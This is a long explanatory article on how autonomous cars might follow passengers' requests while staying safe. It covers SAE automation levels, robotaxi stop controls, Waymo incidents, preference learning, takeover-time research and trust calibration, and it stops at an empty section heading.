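# Passenger control and trust in autonomous vehicles: the compliance problem

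## What did the 2017 paper mean by compliance?

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that software can drive without anyone steering or braking. Engineers call the software and its hardware an automated driving system (ADS). Much of the research on these systems is about what happens outside the car, such as whether the system detects a cyclist, predicts her path and keeps clear of her. A smaller part is about passengers, who no longer drive but may still want a say in how the car drives.

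In 2017 Rowan McAllister, Yarin Gal and five colleagues from the University of Cambridge's engineering department presented *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. They set out three themes that they thought researchers had neglected: safety, interpretability and compliance. Safety meant above all that each component of the software should estimate its own uncertainty and pass the estimate on, so that the car acts cautiously when an earlier component may have misread the scene. Interpretability meant that the car should be able to explain to a passenger what it observes and why it acts as it does. Compliance covered both following the passenger's preferences and obeying the law and social norms.

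### Why a safe car would not be enough

McAllister and colleagues discussed a fatal crash in which an assisted driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and planned its motion accordingly. Better handling of uncertainty might prevent such errors, but they argued that this would not be enough, because passengers have to feel safe before they will trust the technology and use it. They wrote that passengers are apprehensive because the technology is unfamiliar and because they lack control over the car's decisions.

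Explanations partly address unfamiliarity. In the paper's example, a passenger asks why the car suddenly shifted left and learns that it was making room for a cyclist on the right. But an explanation doesn't change how the car drives. A passenger who understands why the car is doing 110 km/h in the rain may still want it to do 90, which requires compliance.

### Requests and their limits

The passenger's side of compliance starts from the everyday experience of being alarmed by an unfamiliar driver's habits and wishing the driver would slow down or give the cyclist ahead more space. A human driver can respond to such a wish, sometimes before anyone speaks, by driving more smoothly when a passenger looks uneasy or is clearly holding something delicate. Autonomous cars could not observe such cues in 2017, so McAllister and colleagues expected that passengers might have to make requests often.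 They wrote that following these "high-level directives" could reassure people by giving them a sense of control. In the slides for their conference talk, they called this "back seat driving" within a safe operational envelope.

That envelope is the set of manoeuvres that count as safe and legal. The authors say the car should accept only requests that fall inside it, so that passengers are protected from liability if there is a crash. They expected the manufacturer, or perhaps the software provider, to weigh the flexibility it offers passengers against its own tolerance for liability. The envelope they describe is therefore partly a business decision. Two companies with equally capable cars could draw it differently, so a request to overtake a tractor might be accepted by only one of them.

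The car must obey laws and norms whether or not the passenger asks for anything. Engineers have to build regional traffic rules into the system, which the 2017 paper describes as a technical obstacle because a traffic rule is a logical statement, whereas deep learning systems learn their behaviour from examples. The paper calls research on combining the two "extremely sparse" and promises to comment on it, but hardly does so. Its three-paragraph section on compliance contains no proposal for making a learned system obey a rule. The paper also doesn't consider what the car should do when law and custom conflict, as on a road where nearly all the traffic is above the speed limit.

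The paper's research proposals serve the passenger instead. Protocols already existed for vehicles to communicate with each other and with infrastructure such as traffic lights, so the paper suggested a "vehicle-to-user" protocol by analogy, without specifying what messages it would carry. It also suggested that the car could learn from a passenger's feedback and offer a personal service. No individual will supply thousands of training examples, so the paper pointed to transfer learning, which reuses what a system has learned on other tasks or from other people, and to data-efficient reinforcement learning, in which the system improves by trial and feedback but needs few trials. The goal was for the car to learn to comply using "a minimal number of interactions". The paper left the choice of a particular method to later work.

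### Passengers and fallback users

What a passenger may reasonably ask for depends on whether she has any duty to drive. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International, provides the usual vocabulary for this and sorts driving automation into six levels. The first two columns below paraphrase the plainer short descriptions in the new edition of September 2026, which the association warns are not the definitions.

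| Level | What the system does | The person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving, though it may warn or brake for a moment | Driver |
| 1 | Supports either steering or speed | Driver, who supervises throughout |
| 2 | Supports both steering and speed | Driver, who supervises throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving under defined conditions, but needs a human after an alert or an evident malfunction | Fallback user |
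| 4 | Does all the driving under defined conditions, and needs no human to reduce the risk when something goes wrong | Passenger |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever and whenever a human could | Passenger |

The distinction between Levels 3 and 4 matters most for compliance. At Level 3, the system can issue a request to intervene, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person prepares to act. SAE International calls that person the fallback-ready user, or fallback user for short. She need not watch the road, but she must be qualified and able to drive, and receptive to the request. At Level 4, the occupant is a passenger with no role in operating the vehicle. The system may still tell her that the motorway is about to end and that she should drive if she wants to complete the trip. If she is asleep, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable,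 stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car could pull onto the shoulder and switch on its hazard lights or, in some circumstances, stop in the lane. UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026), a draft change to a United Nations text on automated driving, uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead.

A person's role depends on the feature in use, so one person can be driver, fallback user and passenger on a single journey without changing seats. The role is set by the system's design rather than the person's behaviour, so someone who dozes off behind the wheel with a Level 3 feature engaged is still the fallback user, even though they are failing to do what the role requires. The public has not always understood these distinctions. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, cite a survey from before the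 first Level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

Kim and colleagues also relay the criticism that the levels leave so little room for user intervention that they imply an "all or nothing" view of human control, in which either the person drives or the system does. This bears directly on compliance because a passenger who never drives but gets the car to slow down has no obvious place in the table.

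### What kind of control the requests amount to

SAE International, following the psychologist John Michon's 1985 work, divides driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort is trip planning, which covers whether to go, when, where and by which route. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as deciding when to overtake or how fast to go. Operational effort is the split-second steering and braking corrections that keep a car in its lane or help it avoid a sudden obstacle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives a time scale of seconds for tactical functions and milliseconds for operational ones. Both SAE and the regulation exclude strategic choices from the driving task that the system performs.

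Two of the three examples in the 2017 paper are tactical. "Slow down" qualifies because SAE International lists choice of speed as a tactical decision. Giving the cyclist more space also qualifies, because the car plans a wider pass or waits behind. Smooth driving for someone with a cake on her lap is harder to classify. Smoothness depends on how sharply the car brakes and steers, which are operational acts, but the passenger only asks for a smooth ride and the system works out every correction. None of the three requests requires a steering wheel or a brake pedal. A spoken request takes a second or more, which is fast enough to influence an overtaking decision but much too slow to avoid a child who runs into the road.

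So the paper's "high-level" directives are high-level only by comparison with steering. SAE International's standard would place them at the middle, tactical level. The standard counts tactical effort as part of operating a vehicle and defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating it, so a person who gives these directives seems not to qualify as a passenger. One of the standard's own examples suggests how to resolve this conflict. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign does not become the remote driver of an automated car that responds, because she has only given the system relevant information. A passenger who asks for more room around a cyclist is in much the same position, since the system still does the driving.

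McAllister and colleagues give no examples of strategic requests. They treat the destination as an input and do not discuss changing it on the way. They also do not mention requests to end the ride or pull over, which a frightened passenger might well want more than anything else on their list. SAE International does provide for such requests. In vehicles without driver controls, passengers may be able to demand a stop, for example by pulling an emergency lever, and the system then either reaches a minimal risk condition or stops in its path. Where the car has a steering wheel, a Level 4 or 5 system may delay handing over to a passenger who asks to drive. In SAE International's example, the system first takes the car out of a fast, tightly spaced convoy, because a human may not be able to drive safely with such small gaps.

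### Where the proposal is weak

The 2017 paper is about fully autonomous vehicles. The authors quote the definition of Level 5 and even suggest adding higher levels for cars that outdrive people. Yet one of their examples of interpretability is "an alarm sounding when the AV does not know what to do", after which the passenger "is required to take control". Someone with that duty is a fallback user, and the car is at Level 3. The slip would matter in practice, because the authors count independence for people who cannot drive among the benefits of the technology, and a blind passenger could do nothing useful about such an alarm. (Whether a sighted, licensed fallback user can respond in time is a question for experiments.)

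The word "control" may be part of the trouble. SAE International strongly discourages using it to describe who is driving, because it has too many technical, legal and popular meanings, and because saying a driver "does not have control" can wrongly suggest the loss of all human authority. McAllister and colleagues use it both for driving and for influence over how the car drives, though a passenger can have a good deal of influence without being able to drive.

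*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* offers little evidence for its central claim. It reports no experiment with passengers, so it cannot show that people who can make requests feel safer than people who cannot. Its only source for the link between following directives and a sense of control is a 1988 article by Ann-Marie Baronas and Meryl Louis in *MIS Quarterly*, a journal of management information systems. That article is about how involving users in the introduction of a new system leads them to accept it. The idea may well apply to a moving car, but that needs testing. Passengers can also feel in control when they are not. For example, a "slow down" button that isn't connected to the car might calm them for a while.

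The paper also proposes no metric for compliance, which is odd because it calls for concrete metrics. McAllister and colleagues suggest ways to score the perception, prediction and decision components, including calibration plots for uncertainty and the probability of a collision. Their closest measure to compliance is ride comfort, which they list among the measures for the whole vehicle, but a car could be very comfortable and ignore its passengers entirely. A usable metric would at least have to count how many safe requests the car carries out and how many unsafe ones it refuses. Whether passengers trust the car more as a result would need a separate measure.

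In its discussion of metrics, the 2017 paper points out that a car that minimised only its risk of collision would never move, so designers must trade safety off against the purposes of the trip. It adds that in compliant systems the user may adjust this trade-off. But elsewhere it says that the car should accept only safe requests. If a passenger can change how much safety the car gives up for speed, it is unclear what the safety envelope still fixes.

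On one reading, the two statements are consistent. Suppose the car considers only manoeuvres whose probability of collision, R, is at most δ, and chooses the one that minimises T + λR, where T is travel time. The passenger sets λ, the weight on risk, and the manufacturer sets δ. She can then ask for a faster or gentler ride, but no request takes the car past the limit. The 2017 paper mentions the value of choosing paths that bound the probability of collision, which fits this reading, but never connects it with the passenger's adjustment. If the passenger could also change δ, the rule about safe requests would exclude nothing, because her request would redefine what is safe. Even with δ fixed, a passenger in a hurry moves the car closer to the limit, and a cyclist beside it bears part of the extra risk.

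## How can a car follow a passenger's wishes and stay safe?

A passenger on her way to a meeting is stuck behind a cyclist and says, "Can't we get past him? I'm late." The car first has to turn her remark into a manoeuvre it can plan, such as overtaking. It then checks that manoeuvre against the safety envelope. Depending on the result, it overtakes, does something milder that still helps her, or refuses and explains why.

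### From a remark to a manoeuvre

People rarely phrase requests in a form that planning software can use. "Slow down" doesn't specify a speed, and "I'm late" only implies a request to hurry. Large language models suit this step because they can translate loose remarks into settings such as a target speed or a minimum gap. Can Cui and colleagues tested this on a real car in *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (2024). Their system responded to direct commands such as "can you drive faster" and to hints such as "I am really in a hurry now". Adding a memory of each person's earlier preferences reduced the human driver's takeover rate by up to 65.2%. But these drivers could take the wheel when they disliked what the car was doing. A robotaxi passenger can't, so a robotaxi would need another way to detect dissatisfaction.

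Since a language model can misinterpret a request, its output should go to the planner as a proposal and never directly to the steering. If the model interprets "don't pass him" as "pass him", the safety check can still reject an overtake into oncoming traffic. But the check won't catch a mistake that is safe, such as driving to the wrong town because the model gets the destination wrong, so it makes sense for the car to read back any request that would be hard to undo.

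The car checks the manoeuvre that a request would require. It predicts its own path and those of other road users for the next few seconds, and rejects any path that leaves the road, comes too close to someone or breaks a traffic rule. The same request can therefore pass now and fail ten seconds later if a van comes round the bend.

The traffic rules are the contentious part. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts on automated vehicles about a nearly identical case. A passenger has an important meeting, the cyclist ahead is moving at half the car's speed, and the opposite lane is empty, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the law. The framework built from these interviews allows limited,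 justified departures from a rule when strict obedience would undermine more important values, whereas the 2017 paper's envelope permits only legal manoeuvres.

Twelve of the 18 experts were academics and the other six worked in industry, so their answers provide little evidence of what cyclists or police officers would accept. The passenger's case for crossing the line is also fairly weak, because if the car normally travels at 13 m/s (47 km/h), each 100 m behind the cyclist delays her by about 8 seconds.

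The best response is often to grant part of the request. If a passenger asks the car to overtake across a solid line, it could stay behind the other vehicle until the line ends, then pass, and tell her when she will arrive. If it has to refuse, "solid line, I can pass in 300 metres" is more useful than "unable to comply", because she learns what would change the answer. Requests for more caution are usually easier to grant than requests for speed, but a car crawling along a motorway because its passenger is nervous endangers the people behind it.

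### What robotaxi riders can control now

Companies that run robotaxis, or driverless taxis, offer much less than this. Waymo's *In-car features*, the September 2025 edition of Zoox's *Rider Manual*, and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) all describe a way for riders to request a stop. The Cybercab is a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals.

| Operator | How a rider asks to stop | What happens next |
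|---|---|---|
| Waymo | "Pull over" in the app or on the in-car screen | The car finds a safe spot, unless the rider cancels |
| Zoox | "Pull Over" on the touchscreen, or a call to support staff | Staff confirm the request over the car's audio, and the car pulls over at the earliest safe opportunity |
| Tesla Cybercab | "Pull Over" on the touchscreen or in the app, or a Stop button on the ceiling | The car stops at the side of the road as soon as it safely can |
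| Tesla Cybercab, in imminent danger or if the car ignores the request | Door lever pulled fully upwards | The car stops in its lane as soon as it safely can, but at high speed it may pull over instead |

Riders can also adjust the temperature and play music. Tesla lets them change the destination in its app. Waymo's riders can do the same or add stops, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*.

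None of the three documents describes a way for riders to ask for a lower speed or more room around a cyclist. Waymo tells riders that controls other than the screens, seats and windows are "off-limits". Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduces Google's voice assistant, Gemini, to the company's newest cars, the Ojai. A rider can ask Gemini about the history of a monument she is passing or ask it to pull over, but it can't slow the car down or otherwise affect its movement or route, and it receives no real-time driving data.

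In SAE International's terms, these riders have strategic control and almost no tactical control. They still can't make the requests that McAllister and colleagues started from in 2017. One plausible reason is that the company has to test and take responsibility for every driving style it offers.

### Stopping the car

A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops after a time *v*/*a* and a distance *v*²/(2*a*). At 13 m/s, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 6.5 seconds and about 42 m, while hard braking at 6 m/s² takes about 2.2 seconds and 14 m. Any delay before the brakes engage adds to both the time and the distance. Two seconds to speak and interpret a request add 26 m, and if Zoox's staff needed five seconds to confirm a request, the car would travel 65 m in that time.

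Stopping in a shorter distance isn't necessarily safer. Suppose a van is following 15 m behind the car at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car brakes hard, the van hits it at about 7 m/s, even though the van's driver brakes just as hard. The van's driver can avoid a collision if the car brakes gently, and needs to brake only slightly harder than the car, at just over 2.2 m/s².

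A sensible arrangement is for the passenger to decide that the car will stop and for the car to decide where, mainly because the car has more information about its surroundings. A frightened passenger knows that she wants the ride to end, but she probably doesn't know what is behind the car or whether there is a junction or a tram track in the next 42 m. The car has sensors facing every direction and usually a map. The passenger also has to get out afterwards, and opening a door into moving traffic may be more dangerous than riding for another half-minute.

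That division assumes the car understands its surroundings. In December 2024 a Waymo taking Mike Johns, an AI consultant, to the airport in Phoenix began to circle a car park instead. It went round eight times by his count, while its screens showed that it was "finding a spot" to pull over. According to ABC Action News' *Airline passenger gets stuck in self-driving taxi as it drove in circles*, a Waymo representative told him through the car's speakers that staff couldn't control the car and that he needed to use the app. "This problem is between you and the car, not my phone," Johns later told Lake (2025), in *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*.

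Waymo said the delay lasted five minutes, and Johns caught his flight. It isn't clear whether he pressed "Pull over" himself, but the representative was trying to stop the car, and it kept driving in search of a place to stop. At 3 m/s, a plausible speed for a car park, gentle braking would have stopped it in just over 2 m. Almost any spot would have done, so he gained nothing from the car searching a few metres further.

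In May 2026, a Waymo carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove between the cones of a construction zone on Highway 101 near San Francisco and, by Slade's account, accelerated to 70 mph towards what they took to be trucks. "No one was picking up," he said in an interview quoted by The Washington Times (2026). ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) adds that a highway patrol car gave chase, with officers shouting "Stop Waymo". The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

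Here the passengers were right about the danger and the software was wrong. When Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June, it told the US road safety regulator that the cars might fail to recognise a freeway construction zone, or might enter one because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will also rely on that mistake when choosing where to stop, and may rule out the best option, which is to brake where it is. Hard braking from 70 mph stops the car in about 82 m and 5 seconds, whereas looking for an exit can take it past a whole crew of road workers.

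After the recall, three more Waymos entered an active closure on the same highway, and California barred the company from the state's freeways starting 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended commercial freeway rides across the country (Anderson, 2026, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*).

A car can treat a stop request as evidence about the road as well as an instruction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at a given moment there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the car has badly misread its surroundings. Half of all passengers would press an emergency button if it had, and 1 in 1,000 would press it if it had not. Once someone presses the button, the chance that the car is wrong rises to about 5%. That is too low to justify an abrupt halt in a fast lane with traffic close behind, but easily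 high enough for the car to slow down at once and alert a human while it looks for a place to stop.

Tesla already relies on passengers to notice some things that its cars miss. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* says that a car that detects a collision is designed to stop in its lane, and it tells riders to tap "Pull Over" if the car is still moving afterwards. Tesla has also given riders more power to stop the car. In the early months of the service, riders had only the "Pull Over" button, while "Stop in Lane" was reserved for the safety monitor in the front passenger seat, according to Not Tesla App's *How to Restart Your Tesla, Reboot or Reset Your Frozen Screen*. The Cybercab's door lever now gives riders something similar to "Stop in Lane". But at motorway speed the lever may only start a pull-over, which could leave the car to choose where to stop in the situation that Slade described.

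### Learning what a passenger likes

A passenger will soon tire of asking for a gentler ride on every trip, and she would have to ask less often if the car learned her preferences. A car that copied its passenger's own driving would suit many drivers badly, however. Chandrayee Basu and colleagues found in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017) that people tended to want a car that drove more defensively than they did. People preferred the style they believed was their own, but they actually drove more aggressively than that. Copying is also impossible for passengers who have never driven.

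The car can instead learn from choices between pairs of rides. Most people would struggle to name their ideal braking rate in m/s², but they can say which of two rides they liked better. Suppose the car considers only two kinds of passenger, cautious and brisk, and starts by treating them as equally likely. A cautious passenger picks the gentler of two rides with probability 0.8 and a brisk one with probability 0.3. If a new passenger picks the gentler ride twice, the probability that she is cautious is

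0.8² / (0.8² + 0.3²) = 0.64 / 0.73 ≈ 0.88.

The estimate was 0.73 after the first choice alone. If she picks the brisker ride the third time, it falls to 0.67. The method allows for off days and careless answers, so no single choice determines the result.

Real systems replace the two types with a continuous set of weights. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, gave their simulated car three passenger weights, for speed, smooth acceleration and avoiding motion sickness. Each ride *a* gets a vector *r(a)* of scores on these three counts, and the probability that a passenger with weights *w* prefers ride *a* to ride *b* is

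exp(*w*·*r(a)*) / [exp(*w*·*r(a)*) + exp(*w*·*r(b)*)].

After every eight rides, the software updates its estimate of *w* and passes it to the planner. Four times a second, the planner works out the best way to drive for the next ten seconds and carries out the first step.

Mo and colleagues assume that the car can measure a passenger's emotions, for instance with a cabin monitoring system, and that she prefers whichever ride had the higher average emotion score. The car therefore doesn't have to ask her anything, but it can misjudge her preference, since she may look miserable because of a phone call.

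The experiment used three invented passengers instead of human subjects, each tested at low, medium and high susceptibility to motion sickness, on a simulated three-lane highway with 18 other vehicles. Alice cares only about speed, Bob balances speed against comfort, and Zoey likes speed until she feels the first noticeable symptoms, when her score drops sharply. After 256 learning rides per scenario, average emotion scores in seven of the nine scenarios were better than with a car that gave the three aims equal weight.

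The seven improvements are less impressive than they sound. Each average covers only four test rides, and for Alice with low or medium susceptibility, only one ride in four improved. With high susceptibility, her average motion sickness doubled, but the result counts as a success because her score depends on speed alone. In the worst failure, the car took a highly susceptible Zoey slightly past her threshold for 7.75 seconds of one ride, which lowered her four-ride average from 0.7 to −33. A weighted sum lets a small gain in speed offset a small increase in nausea, but Zoey needed a fixed limit on nausea. Learning was also slow. It took 256 rides of up to a minute each, which could total more than four hours of travel per passenger, but McAllister and colleagues had wanted as few interactions as possible.

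Mo and colleagues use two safety layers. The planner gives collision risk a fixed weight that the passenger's preferences can't change. A separate supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds and replaces the planned command if the car would leave the road or come too close to another vehicle. There were no collisions in 2,304 learning rides and 1,188 test rides. The supervisor replaced the planned command on 1.6% of the learning steps, or about four quarter-second steps per minute of driving.

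However, risk can still vary between passengers when its weight is fixed. With the learned weights, the car's shortest time to collision on a ride, assuming speeds and headings stayed the same, averaged 1.55 seconds for Alice, who is highly susceptible, and 4.5 seconds for Bob, whose susceptibility is low. When a passenger puts nearly all her weight on speed, the planner leaves smaller gaps to go faster, and the supervisor has to do more to keep the car safe.

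The backup mechanisms also broke the limits on the car's motion on 106 steps. In 90 of these, the planner had failed to find a solution and used a crude default, and in the other 16 the supervisor was overriding the plan. The largest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2. Most road cars would skid before reaching that, so a real car might not manage the rescue that worked in the simulation. Mo and colleagues conclude that both backups must respect the same limits before anyone tries the method in a physical car. That may be too strict for the supervisor, because sometimes only a hard swerve will avoid a crash. Avoiding the crash should then take priority over the passenger's comfort, but the swerve must still stay within the tyres' grip.

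## Can people take over in time, and is their trust well placed?

A software supervisor can correct a bad command within a fraction of a second. A Level 3 car also depends on a much slower backup, the fallback user, who may be watching a film when the system signals her to take over.

### From the alert to steady driving

When the alert sounds, the fallback user looks up from her film at the road. She then has to understand the scene, including what is ahead and whether anyone is in the next lane. She puts her hands on the wheel and a foot on a pedal, perhaps before she has understood much, and decides whether to brake or steer. Even after her first deliberate move, she may need a while to drive steadily. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a 7-second warning gives her 210 m for all of this.

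Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, the definition Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) use in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. Experimenters generally count a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way as that input. Others use an earlier moment. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), participants took over by pressing a red button on the steering wheel, which a person can do without understanding anything about the road.

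Neither measure shows that the person can then drive well. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2024 paper on the phase after the driver's first input, describes an earlier experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision, although their takeover times may have been good.

### How long people take

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) put 32 BMW employees in a simulator on a motorway at 120 km/h and gave them an absorbing visual task on a screen. They told participants that the automation was flawless and needed no watching unless it sounded an alert. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved aside to reveal a crash in their lane, and the alert sounded at the same moment, 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach the crash. The analysis compared 28 of them with 13 others who drove the same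 road by hand.

Those with 5 seconds first braked after 2.06 seconds on average, and those with 7 seconds after 3.10, so the second group used about half of its extra time before braking. That left roughly 98 m of road for the first group and 130 m for the second. Stopping in 98 m takes steady braking at about 5.7 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop, while stopping in 130 m takes 4.3 m/s². These are averages, and slower people have less time. In the 7-second group, the first deliberate steering came after 3.65 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.33, so someone two standard deviations slower would have had only 0.7 seconds left.

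Gold and colleagues concluded that shorter warnings make people react faster but worse. For people taking over, the hardest acceleration in any direction averaged 6.8 m/s² after a 5-second warning and 5.7 after a 7-second one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .419). The comparison with manual drivers, who averaged only 2.9 and 1.8 in the same two situations, is a stronger result. So 7 seconds were not enough to make up for having been away from the driving. Only a minority of the people taking over looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, which did no harm because the researchers had left the next lane empty. The participants' average age was under 28, so the experiment can't show how a 70-year-old would have done.

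People take much longer to resume control when there is no immediate hazard. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to resume control in ordinary motorway conditions, after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the system. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) gives the range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At the simulated 70 mph, the car travelled about 800 m during the slowest takeover. Newspaper readers were slower, and their times varied more. The slowest driver may have finished her paragraph before taking over, so the figure doesn't show that she needed 25.7 seconds. Eriksson warned that giving drivers 7 seconds' notice of a routine handover could make them swerve or brake harshly when they didn't need to.

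*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Mean takeover times in the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The table gives average differences between conditions tested in the same study.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
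| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Visual task that leaves the hands free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert with sound or vibration, compared with a visual one | −1.41 s |

The results for closed eyes and for the type of alert rest on five or fewer studies each. People with more time can take longer, so the first row doesn't mean that longer warnings are harmful. Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate how fast drivers can take over from how fast they are motivated to.

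Many people take longer than the 2.72-second average, which is an average of averages and covers only the time to the first input. It is therefore not the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely, although *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 paper on tests with real cars, says it is generally considered to be. In the tests where two cars reached the limits of their lane-keeping, one warned the driver 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane and the other 0.47 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels 14 to 17 m in that time, so only someone who was already watching the road could have responded.

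### Why a person who rarely drives is a weak backup

Practice makes people take over about a second faster, and most experiments give them more practice than real driving would. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant went through nine takeovers, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. A commuter with a good Level 3 system might go months without an urgent request, then get one after an hour of boredom. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car, and Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

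Driving skill is a separate problem. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mostly about industrial plants, that operators lose skills they no longer use but must handle the situations the automation can't. A fallback user who lets the car drive all the easy motorway miles will still have to take over in roadworks or heavy rain.

The usual reply is that driver monitoring and longer warnings can make up for this. A camera can tell whether a person's eyes are on the road, on a phone or closed. The system then estimates how long the person would need to take over, and warns them earlier if they are distracted. Liang and colleagues favour this approach, setting the warning time as predicted takeover time plus a buffer. They found that signals of physical readiness and visual attention were consistently validated as predictors, while heart rate and similar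 measures were less reliable. In the studies they compared, recommended warnings ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, with a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds. Together these come to 8.65 seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels about 260 m.

Early warnings should work well when the system can predict the handover, as at the end of a motorway. They work less well for a crash hidden behind another vehicle, because the system can't warn of a hazard before detecting it. People may also treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. And a camera can detect that a person is looking at the road, but not whether she has understood what she sees.

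Monitoring is most useful if the car can do something other than ask the person to take over. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a 2025 simulator experiment, let some people sleep on a reclined seat during the automated drive. When they had to take over, the system raised the backrest and gave them 30 seconds, after which the car came to a standstill. At 30 m/s, a car would travel 900 m in that time. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites researchers who would have the car stop without asking anyone, because they found cases where it was almost impossible for the driver to stabilise the vehicle. A car that can do that reliably has little need for a fallback user, so a passenger could take that seat.

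### When trust is well placed

Whether people respond in time also depends on how much they trust the system. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads a person to rely on the system where it is likely to fail, and undertrust leads her to reject useful help.

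Overtrust delays takeover because a trusting person stops checking. Moritz Körber and colleagues showed this in *Introduction Matters* (2018), where 40 people heard an introduction that either promoted or lowered their trust in an automated car. When they met an obstacle, the high-trust group took over more than a second later on average, and six of them hit it, while nobody in the low-trust group did. Zhang and colleagues point out that the obstacle was visible three seconds before the takeover request, so a wary driver could act without waiting for it.

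Wariness can still do harm. If a nervous fallback user grabs the wheel when the car is about to pass a lorry safely, she replaces a manoeuvre the system had under control with a hurried takeover, with the steep swerves and missed shoulder checks seen in 2013. Robotaxi passengers can't grab the wheel, but one who trusts the car too little may end a safe ride beside a busy road, while one who trusts it too much may say nothing as it drives into a construction zone.

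A passenger's trust can also be right on average but wrong in each kind of situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car handles 99% of ordinary junctions but only 81% of roadworks, and a passenger meets equal numbers of both. If she puts its reliability at 90% everywhere, she is correct on average, but she worries too much at junctions and too little at roadworks, where a request to slow down would be most useful. Asking people how much they trust the car can't reveal these errors, so a good test of calibration would compare their predictions with the car's performance in each kind of situation.

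### What explanations change

McAllister and colleagues hoped that explanations would help passengers to trust the car. In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of explanation on 39 people wearing virtual reality headsets. Everyone took two short simulated rides in a Level 4 car. The car's voice gave vague reasons on one ride, such as stopping for a "traffic sign", and specific reasons on the other, such as stopping for a red traffic light. One of the 22 specific explanations deliberately called a car a van, but this mistake had no effect on the driving.

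| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | .872 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | .423 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | .037 |

People felt about as safe with the specific explanations as with the vague ones, but were more inclined to take over. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that passengers who understood the car's reasoning could compare it with what they would have done. One participant wrote that they wanted to take over because some of the car's decisions didn't match their own. Eleven of the 39 participants had no driving licence, and their wish to take over didn't differ detectably from that of licensed participants, which suggests that it was partly a wish to influence the car.

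The result is tentative. The p-values are not corrected for testing three outcomes, and tripling .037 to correct for this gives .11. A single question measured the wish to take over, and participants could not actually do so. The paper also concludes that both kinds of explanation improved perceived safety, but nobody rode without an explanation, so the evidence for that comes from participants' comments and earlier research.

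The experiment measured passengers' feelings but not whether those feelings were accurate. The car obeyed every rule and hit nothing on either ride, so no one needed to take over for safety. To test whether trust matched how well the car drove, the researchers would have had to let it drive badly sometimes and see whether specific explanations helped passengers notice. They say they plan to vary the rate of perception errors in future work.

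### What the surveys measure

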